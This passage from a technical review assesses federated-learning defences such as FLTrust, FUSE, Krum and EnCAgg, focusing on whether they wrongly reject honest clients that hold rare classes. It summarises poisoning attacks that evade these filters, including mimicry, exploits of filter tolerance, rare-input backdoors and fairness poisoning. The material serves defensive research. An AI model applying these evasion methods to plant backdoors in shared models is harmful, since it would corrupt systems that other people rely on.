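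Cao and colleagues tested biased trusted data. They drew a chosen fraction of the 100 trusted examples from one class and the rest evenly from the others, and concluded that FLTrust works as long as the trusted data don't differ too much from the clients' data. However, this makes one class too common without removing another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a class is missing. If half the examples come from one of ten classes, each of the other nine still has five or six.

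Their theory doesn't settle the question either. It bounds the error for any number of attackers, but assumes that the server and all clients have data from the same distribution, which rules out label skew.

### FL-CLEANER and activation maps

A model's internal behaviour might reveal an attack even if the update looks no stranger than an honest one. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, examine activation maps, the numbers that a network's layers produce as it processes an image. Before training, the server

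1. trains its own copy of the model on a small set of images, 250 in most tests,
2. saves the activation maps from ten later passes over these images, and subtracts their geometric median, and
3. trains a second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to compress these maps and reconstruct them, given each image's class.

In every round, the server then feeds the same images to each client's model, again subtracts the geometric median, and measures the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the result. An attacker's activation maps should differ from those the autoencoder was trained on, so the error should be large.

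An earlier method by the same group rejected every client with an above-average error. In a round without attackers, that rejects about half of the honest clients. Ben Ghali and colleagues also found that honest clients with the most unusual data had errors similar to those of attackers. They therefore train the autoencoder differently and replace the threshold with a rule they call trust propagation. The server sorts the errors, accepts the client with the lowest, and keeps accepting the next client as long as the gap between the two errors is at most

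$$\delta = 0.3\,(\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min}) .$$

It rejects all remaining clients at the first larger gap, so a client with a high error can pass if other clients' errors fill the gap between its error and the rest.

Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, with 100 clients, 50 of them per round. They divided the data in two ways, one with Dirichlet skew ($\alpha = 1$) and one with two classes per client and very different amounts of data. Thirty percent of all clients were attackers, which reversed their updates, added noise, sent a constant or scaled their updates by ten. FL-CLEANER rejected all the attackers and no honest clients. Without attackers, it rejected fewer than 1 percent of honest clients. It also blocked two kinds of backdoor in tests that used only Dirichlet skew.

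The rule may explain why false rejections occurred only when there were no attackers. Suppose five honest clients have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6. The range is 0.6, so the largest permitted gap is 0.18, and the server rejects the last client. If an attacker with an error of 10 joins, it widens the range and raises the permitted gap to 2.7, so the server accepts all five honest clients and rejects only the attacker.

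The rule is also unsuitable for very small groups. With four clients there are only three gaps between errors, so the largest is at least a third of the range, and the server always rejects at least one client unless all four errors are identical. This could be a problem for a network of four hospitals, but not for the 50 clients per round in these tests.

The low false-positive rate is weak evidence about rare classes, because it is an overall rate and Ben Ghali and colleagues did not report results by class. In the split with two classes per client, about 20 of the 100 clients would have held each class, so no class was rare.

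### RAB²-DEF and explanations of predictions

Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) designed *RAB²-DEF* to avoid rejecting what they call poor clients, honest clients with a skewed mix of classes or unusual features. For each validation image, the server computes a local linear explanation of each client's model, a map of how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. A client's score $f_i$ is the sum of the similarities between its maps and those of the other clients.

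The idea is that a model trained on skewed data may be less accurate but still rely on relevant parts of the image. In one example with a handwritten zero, a map of the parts that such a client's model relied on roughly followed the digit's outline, while the maps for the attackers' models were scattered over the image.

The server measures how far each client falls short of the best score, $X_i = \max_j f_j - f_i$, and rejects a client if

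$$X_i \ge (\ln 4 + 1.5 \ln 3)\, \bar X \approx 3.03\, \bar X ,$$

where $\bar X$ is the average shortfall. The threshold comes from a standard outlier test for an exponential distribution. If honest clients' shortfalls really follow that distribution, the rule rejects about 4.8 percent of them when there are no attackers.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested RAB²-DEF on handwritten digits divided by writer, on Fashion-MNIST with 500 clients and on CIFAR-10 with 100. The attackers flipped labels, sent random weights or planted a backdoor. The researchers compared RAB²-DEF with DDaBA, an earlier method that ranks clients by accuracy on server data. Depending on the dataset and attack, DDaBA rejected an average of 0.25 to 1.72 poor clients per round, and RAB²-DEF rejected 0 to 0.31. Both removed most of the attackers. In its worst rounds, DDaBA rejected five poor clients, which the researchers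 describe as all of them. If every round had five, the highest averages would mean that DDaBA rejected about 34 percent of poor clients and RAB²-DEF about 6 percent.

This count is useful because it separates unusual honest clients from the rest. It also suggests that the type of test matters, since both methods used the same server data. But the poor clients could be unusual in many ways, and the results don't include accuracy on individual classes. The server also had 2,000 to 8,000 images covering every class, far more data than in FLTrust.

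The accuracy of poor clients rose too, for example from 70 to 85 percent on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor attack. But for a rejected client, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used the accuracy of the model that client had trained alone. The difference therefore measures how much a client loses when it can't use the shared model, and doesn't measure how much worse the shared model becomes without that client's data.

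RAB²-DEF still compares clients with one another, but it uses their explanation maps instead of their updates. If two rare-class clients out of ten produced equally unusual maps and the other eight produced identical ones, each rare-class client's shortfall would be five times the average, and the server would reject both. The method therefore protects rare classes only if rare-class clients' models process ordinary images much as other clients' models do.

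### Treating a group as a sign of honesty

Updates that are far from the majority but close to each other may come from a minority of clients with similar data. Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, propose that the server look for such groups and reject only the updates that remain isolated. They test three ways of finding the groups.

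The first way to look for groups of similar clients is microaggregation. Clients publish attributes such as sex or ethnicity, and the system sorts them into clusters of between $k$ and $2k-1$ similar clients. The server then looks for outliers within each cluster, so a minority client no longer has to resemble the majority. The second way fits a mixture of several bell curves to the updates and rejects any update that is improbable under every curve. The third uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. An update starts or extends a cluster if it has enough neighbours within a chosen radius, and the server rejects updates that belong to no cluster.

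The experiments used three tabular datasets of personal data, and the minorities were Black people, athletes from South and South-East Asia, and divorced bank customers. Each minority client held only records from the minority. Two of the datasets had 19 minority clients out of 50, and the third had 29 out of 90. Each dataset also had one attacker with flipped labels. The baseline rejected updates that were too far from the average.

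Singh and colleagues counted the honest minority updates that each method rejected over 100 rounds. Dividing each count by the number of minority clients times the 100 rounds gives that method's false-positive rate for the minority, expressed here as a percentage.

| Dataset | Distance from average | Microaggregation | Mixture of bell curves | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 9.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
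| Athletes | 13.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Bank marketing | 14.3 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 8.6 |

Looking for groups thus removed about 30 to 45 percent of the false rejections. The result is valuable because few other studies count rejections for a defined minority. But these minorities made up 32 to 38 percent of the clients, far more than the holders of a rare class would. The attack is also easy for this kind of test to detect, because a single attacker can't form a group.

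The minority clients were probably more alike than real ones would be. The income data contain 4,228 records of Black people, but the 19 minority clients held 1,500 records each, or 28,500 in total, so each record must appear almost seven times on average. The other two datasets have the same problem. Clients with overlapping records send similar updates, which helps any method that looks for groups.

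The repetition may also explain some very high accuracies. Microaggregation reached up to 97.8 percent accuracy for Black people in the income data, while a model trained on all the data in one place reached 87.3 percent. If the same records appear in one client's training data and another's test data, the model may have memorised them. The rejection counts are more trustworthy than the accuracies, although the repetition affects them too.

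### Bridges between sparse updates

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite assumption about groups. They expect honest updates to be scattered, because clients' data differ, and attackers' updates to lie close together. Their server doesn't need trusted data, but it needs at least two clients known to be honest.

The server first reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It then groups the updates with DBSCAN, using a radius set by the distances between the known honest clients. It uses these same clients to identify the honest cluster, rejects every other cluster, and keeps isolated points for further checking.

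Next, a small neural network generates artificial updates near the edge of the honest cluster. Suppose the radius is 1, the edge of the cluster is at 0 and an honest update is at 1.8. The update is too far away to join the cluster. But if the network places several artificial points at about 0.9, they are within the radius of both, and a second run of DBSCAN connects the update to the cluster. The server then deletes the artificial points, averages the real updates in the cluster and rejects all others.

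The server also rejects any update more than three radii from every known honest client, to stop attackers from building a chain of their own. But if all the known clients have common classes, their updates become more similar as the model learns those classes, so the radius shrinks. A rare-class update stays where it was and can end up many radii away, in which case the server rejects it even if a bridge connects it to a known client.

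Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and on news recommendations with 50. Attackers made up either 10 or 60 percent of clients and used three attacks, two of which keep malicious updates close to honest ones. On CIFAR-10, EnCAgg reached 81.6 percent accuracy without attackers and at least 80.4 percent under every attack. FLTrust's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 56.5 percent when 10 percent of clients used ALIE, the attack that also defeated FUSE on AGNews. FLTrust did much better in Cao and colleagues' tests, which did not include ALIE.

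The evidence for the bridges themselves is weak. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they divided the data among clients, and they don't report a false-positive rate or accuracy by class. When they removed the generating network in a test on news recommendations, performance dropped by only about 0.1 points. The bridges may have rescued few updates, or the rescued updates may have mattered only for rare cases, which barely affect an overall score.

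### Treating similarity as a sign of attack

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, relies on similarity even more directly. Ben Ghali and colleagues describe it as identifying attackers by looking for clients that behave alike. This makes sense if one attacker runs many fake clients with the same goal, since honest clients with different data should differ more.

A rule that penalises similar clients makes the opposite error to Krum's. It is unlikely to penalise the only client with a rare class, because that client's updates don't resemble anyone else's. But if five clinics treat the same rare disease and have few other patients, their updates may be nearly identical, and the rule would treat them as copies controlled by one attacker.

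EnCAgg can make the same mistake. If the five clinics' updates form their own dense cluster, the server rejects them in the first step, before any bridge could connect them. A single clinic's update would count as an isolated point, and the server would reconsider it. Singh and colleagues' DBSCAN instead accepts the five clinics as a minority and rejects the single one.

Neither assumption holds in general. Whether a small cluster is more likely to be honest depends on how the attackers coordinate and how many honest clients share the same unusual data, and the server usually lacks this information.

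### A client that is alone in holding a class

Methods that trust groups of similar clients can't help a client that has no similar peers. Its update has no close neighbours whether it is honest or malicious, so the server can't tell which it is by counting neighbours. Microaggregation has the same problem. Every cluster must have at least $k$ members, so a client with no similar peers is grouped with dissimilar ones and is the outlier there too.

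Even when several clients hold a class, only one of them may take part in a given round, which is why Multi-Krum usually rejected the Southwest clients in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Singh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used DBSCAN with a minimum of five points. With that setting, DBSCAN would need at least five Southwest clients in the same round to recognise them as a separate group. If ten of the 200 clients are Southwest clients and each round draws ten clients, a Southwest client that takes part has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being joined by at least four others.

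The server's own examples can help a rare-class client even when no other client has that class. With equal numbers of both classes in the server's trusted data, FLTrust gives one rare-class client among ten its full 10 percent of the weight. FedVal, with the same average losses as before, gives it about 30 percent, because no other client does as well on the rare class. But the server must already have labelled examples of that class.

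## Whether attackers can pass as rare-class clients

Every defence described so far evaluates a client by what it sends, whether the server measures the update or tests the resulting model. If an attacker can send exactly what an honest rare-class client would send, no such defence can reject the attacker and keep the honest client. The easiest way for an attacker to do this is to copy an honest rare-class client's update.

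### Copying an honest client

In the attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call mimicry, the attackers pick one honest client and send the same update as that client in every round. Honest training produced that update, so a copy passes any test that the original passes. The copies still do harm, because they give the chosen client several times its proper weight and pull the model towards that client's classes.

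Bao and He give a limit on this pull. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average class mix of the honest clients and $\pi^*$ the mix of the client that the attackers copy. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers and the server averages all updates, the class mix behind the average is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{f}{n}\Big)\bar\pi + \frac{f}{n}\,\pi^* .$$

Subtracting $\bar\pi$ and adding up the absolute changes over all classes gives

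$$\lVert \Delta\bar\pi \rVert_1 = \frac{f}{n}\,\lVert \pi^* - \bar\pi \rVert_1 \le \frac{2f}{n} .$$

The limit has a factor of 2 because other classes lose whatever share one class gains. With 20 percent attackers, the limit is 0.4, so at most 20 percentage points of the mix can move between classes.

The shift is largest when the attackers copy a client that has only a rare class. If the class makes up 1 percent of honest data and 20 percent of clients are attackers, it would count for 20.8 percent of the average, and every other class would lose a fifth of its weight. If the attackers instead copy a client with none of the rare class, the rare class's share falls only from 1 to 0.8 percent, so under plain averaging mimicry can distort the class balance but can't remove a class entirely.

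Robust rules can make this limited shift much larger. In the earlier example of clients holding −1 or +1, suppose there are ten honest clients of each kind and five attackers copy a client with +1. The plain average moves from 0 to 0.2. Krum and both medians return +1, because 15 of the 25 values are now +1. This happens in every round while the attackers keep copying.

The bucketing test in which five of 25 clients copied one honest client simulated a mimicry attack. It used MNIST with each digit about equally common. The table gives the percentage test accuracies without bucketing.

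| Rule | Similar mix of digits on every client | Different digits on different clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The copies had little effect when all clients had similar data, but when the clients had different digits, the server did best with no defence. Krum's score is what a model would get if it recognised fewer than four of the ten digits. Some of that loss would occur without the attackers, since Krum and the medians also lose classes when there is no attack, but the table doesn't separate the two causes.

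Attackers can evade a check for identical updates, which honest clients with different data never send, by varying their copies slightly. They then look like several clinics that treat the same rare disease, and the server again has to choose between FoolsGold's rule, which penalises such a group, and a rule like that of Singh and colleagues, which accepts it.

A better reply is that copying requires seeing another client's update. Attackers can do this in the theory, but not in a system with encrypted connections. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a client could estimate the combined update fairly well from the shared models it received, with a cosine of about 0.8 between the estimate and the true update. But an estimate of the combined update reveals little about one rare-class client's contribution. An attacker who has real examples of the rare class, however,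 doesn't need to see anyone's update, because it can train honestly on those examples and send the result.

Such an attacker passes every test, but its update also trains the model correctly, so it does little damage. When attackers in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments exactly copied an honest client with a high loss, accuracy under FUSE stayed within one or two points of its level without attackers.

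### Using the filter's tolerance

Attackers can do more damage by departing from honest behaviour as far as the filter allows. FUSE's tests of class fit and scale have to be somewhat loose, because honest updates are noisy and honest clients' losses vary, so many updates that no honest client would send still pass. In q-fair training, for example, a client's class mix determines how large its update should be, but FUSE checks only that the scale isn't far above the median.

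Sun and colleagues built an attack that stays inside these limits. On CIFAR-10 it reduced final accuracy to 65.6 percent, compared with 82.4 percent in clean training. The most damaging of the seven standard attacks had reduced FUSE's accuracy to 73.9 percent.

The damage was greater in the middle of training. Between rounds 200 and 299, accuracy reached 54.1 percent without an attack, but four versions of the attack held it between 12.7 and 20.9 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The final figure of 65.6 percent comes from the version that had done the least damage by then. Sun and colleagues report no final accuracy for the other three, so an adapted attack may do more damage than that figure suggests.

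FUSE always rejects four updates, so each attacker who passes causes an honest client to be rejected, as under ALIE on AGNews. Sun and colleagues note that the adapted updates can fit the known classes better than the typical honest update does.

In another of their tests, the attackers sent ordinary values for the network's final layer, the only part that FUSE inspects in image models, and harmful values for the rest. Training collapsed on all three image datasets. On MNIST, FUSE rejected 29 percent of the attackers' updates and 28 percent of the honest ones. Rejecting four of the 14 clients at random would have given 28.6 percent for both. On CIFAR-10, training also collapsed when FUSE inspected the whole network, so inspecting more layers isn't enough.

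These attackers can exploit whatever variation a filter accepts, including the variation it allows among ordinary clients, so none of them had to pass as a rare-class client. A filter that tolerates unusual class mixes does give them more variation to exploit.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang and colleagues studied attacks that target rare examples themselves, using backdoors on inputs that are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data. They call a set of labelled examples a $p$-edge-case set if every input in it has a probability of at most $p$, for some small $p$ above zero. They exclude a probability of zero because inputs wholly outside the data are easier to detect.

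The mislabelled Southwest planes were one of five such attacks. In another, the attacker labelled sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The other three involved people in certain ethnic dress, tweets about a Greek film director and sentences about Athens. Such a backdoor causes errors for a small group of users.

Wang and colleagues tested five defences: norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a small amount of random noise. Some attackers could choose only their training data, while others could also control how far their update moved from the current shared model. With careful tuning, attackers with this extra control got the backdoor past all five defences. Krum could strengthen the backdoor, because when it selects the attacker's update, no honest updates dilute that update in that round.

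Attackers who could choose only their data did less well than those who also controlled the update. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped them, while norm clipping and the geometric median did not. On tweets, they got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. The claim that rare-input backdoors defeated every defence of the time therefore holds only for attackers who also control the update.

An attacker can shape its update to look typical, but an honest client with unusual photographs sends whatever its training produces. In a separate run, Krum never picked an honest client with photographs of Southwest planes. A rule as strict as Krum can therefore accept a capable attacker's update and reject updates from the clients whose data contradict the attack.

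In a further experiment on all five tasks, Wang and colleagues divided the rare examples between the attacker and honest clients, who labelled them correctly. The attacker held all, half or a tenth of the examples. The backdoor became weaker in every task as the honest clients' share grew. Wang and colleagues think that honest training on these examples erases the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong at an even split, so a few honest clients with the right examples aren't a complete defence.

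As with the green cars, a filter that rejects these honest clients can help the attacker. Suppose the attacker and the honest clients each hold half of the images of the kind the attacker mislabels. If the filter rejects the honest clients and misses the attacker, the model learns only from the wrong labels, as if the attacker had held every example. If the filter rejects both, the backdoor fails, but the model learns nothing about those images. The splitting experiment didn't compare runs with and without such a filter, so the size of this effect is unknown.

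Inspecting the finished model for backdoors is also hard. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network agrees with a correct reference on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They also construct a backdoor that gradient-based search almost certainly misses. The faulty network's output is constant everywhere and the correct answer differs only in a tiny region, so outside that region the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. Both results describe worst cases. A server with photographs of Southwest planes would find the Southwest backdoor in seconds, but it usually has no reason to test for it.

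### Poisoning that leaves accuracy almost unchanged

An attacker can also harm a group of people without a specific trigger. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who make a model treat two groups unequally while keeping its accuracy close to normal. It measures the harm by the equal opportunity difference, the gap between the groups' recall on the positive class. It cites earlier work in which a single attacker increased another measure of group disparity by up to 90 percent.

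In their defence, each client reports the gap $G_k$ that its own model shows on its own data, and the server gives the client the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - G_k}{\sum_j (\eta - G_j)},$$

with $\eta$ slightly above 1. A client with a larger gap gets less weight but never zero.

Trivedi and colleagues tested this with three clients, one of them an attacker. On credit-card data from Taiwan, a moderate attack produced a gap of 0.55 but lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by only about half a percentage point, so checking accuracy alone would hardly reveal the attack. The weighting reduced the attacker's share from a third to about a fifth.

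On the Adult income data, the same rule gave the attacker slightly more than a third of the weight at three of the four attack strengths. The honest clients' own models already had large fairness gaps, so the attacker looked comparatively fair. As in the earlier cases, though on a different measure, honest clients lost weight because their data made them resemble the clients the rule was meant to detect. These attacks were also less well hidden, since they lowered the attacker's accuracy by 6 to 24 points.

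The experiments show that such poisoning can go undetected by an accuracy check. Trivedi and colleagues didn't test rules like Krum or FUSE, so their results don't show that the updates would pass as normal under those rules. The experiments also assume that attackers report their own gap truthfully, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

One result from Trivedi and colleagues bears directly on how much bias an attacker must give up to pass as honest. They tested FairFed, an older rule that gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the average, against an attacker that aimed for that average. On German credit data the attacker succeeded, and its weight rose from 0.342 to 0.349. But the honest clients there had gaps of zero, so the attacker had to give up most of its bias to match them. Its gap was 0.145, compared with 0.696 when it attacked without aiming for the average. On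 the other two datasets, where honest clients were less fair, the attacker kept about 60 percent of its bias but never fully matched the average.

An attacker who blends in with honest clients can do only about as much harm as they already do. That harm is small when honest clients are alike, but under strong label skew, honest updates differ so much that an attacker can stay within their range and still change the model substantially.

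### Clients who exaggerate their own data

Augello and colleagues define a selfish client, which is neither honest nor malicious, as one that alters its update to make the shared model fit its own data as well as possible. Their example is a healthcare provider with rare or high-quality data. Its data are real and its labels correct, but it claims more influence than its share of the training examples justifies.

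Five attackers who mimic a rare-disease clinic by copying its update change the direction of the average exactly as the clinic would if it selfishly multiplied its own update by six. The clinic's single long update is easier to spot, however, than five of normal length.

Augello and colleagues ran tests with 50 clients, each with two classes, on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of human movement. One selfish client could raise the shared model's accuracy on its own data by up to 39 percent and more than quadruple the variance of accuracy across clients. When several clients were selfish, they worked against one another and everyone's results got worse. Without a defence, accuracy fell as low as 18.9 percent.

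Rejecting a selfish client would throw away its real data, so Augello and colleagues try to undo the exaggeration instead. The server flags any update whose length exceeds the median length by more than 2.5 times a robust estimate of the usual spread. It then replaces the flagged update $u$ with

$$u' = \beta u + (1 - \beta)\, u_{\text{med}},$$

where $u_{\text{med}}$ is the coordinate-wise median of all updates and $\beta$ is chosen to give $u'$ the median length. In their five-client example, a client whose true update is $(0.40, 0.90)$ sends $(1.39, 1.47)$, and the server recovers $(0.52, 0.96)$. In the larger tests, the method caught every selfish client at this threshold, with some false positives, and kept accuracy steady however selfish the clients were.

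The method relies on a proof that a selfish update must be longer than the client's true one to have any effect. Augello and colleagues state that a long update need not be selfish. Honest clients with a class the model hasn't learned also send long updates, and the ten-client example shows what happens to them.

Early in training, the eight common-class clients send $(1,0)$ and the two rare-class clients send $(0,1)$. All the updates have the same length, so the server flags nobody and returns the correct average, $(0.8, 0.2)$. Later, the common-class updates have shrunk to $(0.05, 0)$, while the rare-class updates have barely shrunk, to $(0, 0.98)$. The server now flags both rare-class clients and replaces their updates with about $(0.050, 0.005)$. This leaves the rare class with about half a percent of the influence it would have in the correct average, which is hardly better than rejecting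 its updates.

The published tests on CIFAR-10 couldn't reveal this problem. The dataset's ten classes are equally large, so about ten of the 50 clients would have held each one, and no class was rare.

Whether a long update counts as cheating also depends on the system's rules. In q-fair training, clinics are supposed to multiply their updates by their loss, which would be selfish in ordinary training.

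### The evidence that would settle the question

Mimicry shows that attackers can pass as rare-class clients. It is still unclear how much harm they can do while they pass. FUSE reports harm ranging from one or two points for exact copies to about 17 points for an attack that exploited the filter's tolerance, but both figures come from data in which all classes were equally large.

A decisive experiment would include a class that only a few honest clients hold and attackers who know the filter and try to make the model fail on that class. It would report how often the server accepts those honest clients' updates, how often it accepts the attackers' updates, and the model's recall on the class. None of the experiments described here reports all three under such an attack.

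The experiment would also need two comparison runs. In the first, the server would keep only the honest clients, which would show the best achievable recall. In the second, it would reject every client that appears to hold the class, honest or not. Keeping these clients, attackers included, helps the class if recall under attack stays above its level in the second run, and hurts it if recall falls below.

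Experiments should vary the number of attackers relative to the number of honest holders. Under the breakdown theorem, no guarantee is possible once the two numbers are roughly equal, but in practice an attack may need more attackers than that, or may do serious damage with fewer. Repeating Wang and colleagues' split of the rare examples with the filter on and off would show how much the honest holders' data weaken a backdoor, and how much of that protection the filter removes.

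Better evidence about a particular system may have to come from outside the updates. A network of hospitals can check that each member exists and has joined only once, which makes it hard for one attacker to pose as five clinics. Checking what a member trained on is harder. Trivedi and colleagues point out that authenticating a report shows who sent it but not whether its contents are correct. For future work, they suggest a cryptographic proof that the client computed its score properly on its own data. A hospital that trained exactly as instructed on deliberately mislabelled scans would still pass, because such a proof wouldn't show whether the labels were correct.

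## How strict the filter should be, and whether rare classes gain from it

Attackers can pass as honest clients with unusual data, so no filter is guaranteed to remove all the attackers and none of those clients. Whoever runs the server therefore has to choose how many updates to reject. A strict filter does some harm to a rare class in every round, even without an attacker. With a lenient filter, the harm begins only when an attack comes, but it may then be severe.

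### What a wrong setting costs

Sun and colleagues measured the harm done by an overly strict filter. They trained on MNIST with ten honest clients per round, kept FUSE's setting at $\hat f = 4$ and lowered the true number of attackers from four to zero. The last column covers the fifth of honest clients with the highest losses. It gives the share of their loss-based weight that they kept after filtering, under whichever of the seven attacks was worst for them.

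| Attackers per round | Lowest accuracy, % | Honest updates rejected, % | Weight kept by the highest-loss fifth, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.4 | 0–17 | 84 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 10–20 | 84 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 20–31 | 73 |
| 1 | 93.6 | 30–35 | 69 |
| 0 | 93.9 | 40 | 61 |

Accuracy did not fall, and it rose slightly as the attackers left, while the weight kept by high-loss clients fell from 84 to 61 percent. An operator who watched only accuracy would think the extra strictness did no harm. The table comes from a single random seed. In attack-free runs with five seeds, raising $\hat f$ from 0 to 4 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on MNIST, and raised it by 0.9 points on EMNIST. The highest-loss fifth kept between 53 and 79 percent of its weight.

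Rejecting four of ten clients at random would leave 60 percent, so the extra rejections on MNIST did not fall disproportionately on high-loss clients. A filter does more harm when it rejects the same client every time.

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* gives a small example of that. Six clients trained a network on the logical function OR, and only one had examples of a particular input, which made up 8 percent of all the data. There were no attackers, but the defences still discarded one model per round. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, the network scored 100 percent on the other five clients' data and 50 percent on the sixth client's, where half the examples were of that input. Overall accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 100 percent under plain averaging.

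Setting $\hat f$ too low does more visible harm than setting it too high. With four attackers and $\hat f = 2$, FUSE's accuracy on MNIST under the worst attack was 81.9 percent, compared with 92.4 percent at the correct setting and 92.9 percent at $\hat f = 6$. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts this asymmetry.

Sun and colleagues tried replacing the fixed number with a threshold, rejecting only updates whose scores were more than three median absolute deviations above the median. Without attackers, this rejected 2.8 to 5.7 percent of honest updates instead of 40 percent. But under attack, it caught only 71 to 79 percent of the attackers' updates, compared with 88 to 97 percent for the fixed number.

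### Rules that choose the number themselves

Two recent methods avoid asking the operator for $\hat f$. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, propose ArKrum, which estimates it from the distances between updates. For each client, the server

1. sorts the squared distances from that client's update to the others,
2. removes any distance that is farther above the median than the smallest distance is below it, and
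3. splits the remaining list in two where this leaves the least variation within each part, and uses the split to estimate the number of attackers.

The server then finds the client with the lowest Krum score and averages the $n - \hat f$ updates closest to that client's.

In the earlier example of eight honest clients at $(1,0)$ and two honest rare-class clients at $(0,1)$, each common-class client has seven others at squared distance 0 and two at squared distance 2. A rule that estimates the number of attackers from a jump in these distances will give two, which is the size of the rare group. It makes this error because the distances contain no information about who is honest.

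Yang and Imam tested ArKrum on MNIST and on tweets with 100 clients, 48 of them attackers. When attackers sent random noise, ArKrum matched a version of Multi-Krum that was given the true number of attackers. When attackers trained on flipped labels, every Krum-based rule failed, and on MNIST with label skew, plain averaging did better than all of them. Every experiment had 48 attackers, so the results don't show how many ArKrum would estimate when there are none, which is the case that matters most for rare classes.

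Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, do without a number altogether. Their server estimates a probability $\theta_k$ that client $k$ is honest and uses it as the client's weight:

$$v = \frac{\sum_k \theta_k u_k}{\sum_k \theta_k}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \left( 1 + \frac{1-\bar\theta}{\bar\theta} \cdot \frac{1}{\phi_k} \right)^{-1} .$$

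Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of the current probabilities, and $\phi_k$ is the height of a bell curve at the distance between $u_k$ and $v$. The server takes the width of the curve from the weighted spread of the updates, and repeats all three calculations until they settle. (The published algorithm starts every $\theta_k$ at 1. Taken literally, that makes the fraction with $\bar\theta$ zero and nothing ever changes, so a working version has to start lower.)

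This method still scores clients by distance. In the ten-client example, if every client's probability starts at 0.9, the probabilities of the two rare-class clients fall to 0.46, then 0.07, then practically zero, and the result approaches $(1,0)$. With the large noise of the earlier calculation, the rare class would keep about 19 percent of the weight, close to its fair share of 20 percent. The method is therefore lenient when honest updates scatter widely and strict when most of them agree, as they may late in training.

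In tests with 20 clients, Bayesian aggregation was as accurate as plain averaging when there were no attackers. When 40 percent of clients reversed and enlarged their updates, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88 percent. Multi-Krum matched that, but Karakulev and colleagues had to specify how many updates it should keep. The coordinate-wise median reached about 65 percent. They report overall accuracy and backdoor success rates, but not accuracy for each class.

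### How many attackers to expect

Tests with 40 or 48 percent attackers may have little to do with real systems. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that an attacker could corrupt the training data on at most about 0.1 percent of the phones in a large deployment. They put the limit at 0.01 percent for an attacker who sends arbitrary updates, which requires breaking into the device. Earlier research on untargeted attacks had assumed 20 to 50 percent. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them.

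Even plain averaging was fairly robust at these realistic shares. On CIFAR-10, corrupted data lowered its accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, and arbitrary updates lowered it to 82.9 percent. On the other two datasets, arbitrary updates lowered accuracy by 9 and 10 points, although a later section of the same paper puts the larger loss at about 2 points. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm clipping, which takes little computation, protects such systems as well as the more elaborate rules.

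The main reason is that the server samples few clients. If 0.1 percent of phones are compromised and each round uses 50, about 95 percent of rounds contain no attacker, and only one round in 840 contains two or more. A server could then set $\hat f = 1$, and Multi-Krum would discard one update per round. Guarding against 20 percent attackers would mean discarding ten. Under Bao and He's condition, the guarantee covers a class only if at least $2\hat f + 1$ clients hold it, which is three of the 50 clients in the first case and 21 in the second.

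If these estimates are right, much of the conflict over rare classes on phones comes from filters that guard against more attackers than exist. However, the limits of 0.1 and 0.01 percent come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems, so they knew the systems unusually well but had an interest in the answer. The researchers also assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts.

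They also studied only untargeted attacks and measured only overall accuracy, which can hide the loss of a whole rare class. For a rare class, the number of attackers matters mainly relative to the number of honest phones that hold the class. Suppose one phone in a thousand has corrupted data. If one in a hundred holds the class, there are ten honest holders for every corrupted phone. If only one in a thousand holds it, the two groups are equally large, and the breakdown theorem rules out a guarantee.

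Small networks are different, because one dishonest hospital among 20 is already 5 percent of the members. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that model poisoning is unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Their experiments don't test this judgement about incentives and security.

Later work still tests much larger shares of attackers. Karakulev and colleagues cite the warning that high shares may be unrealistic, then test 20 to 45 percent. In Sun and colleagues' main comparison, attackers sent 29 percent of the updates. Such tests help show when a defence breaks, but they are little help in judging whether a rare class gains from the defence in a system with few or no attackers.

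### Evidence that small classes gain

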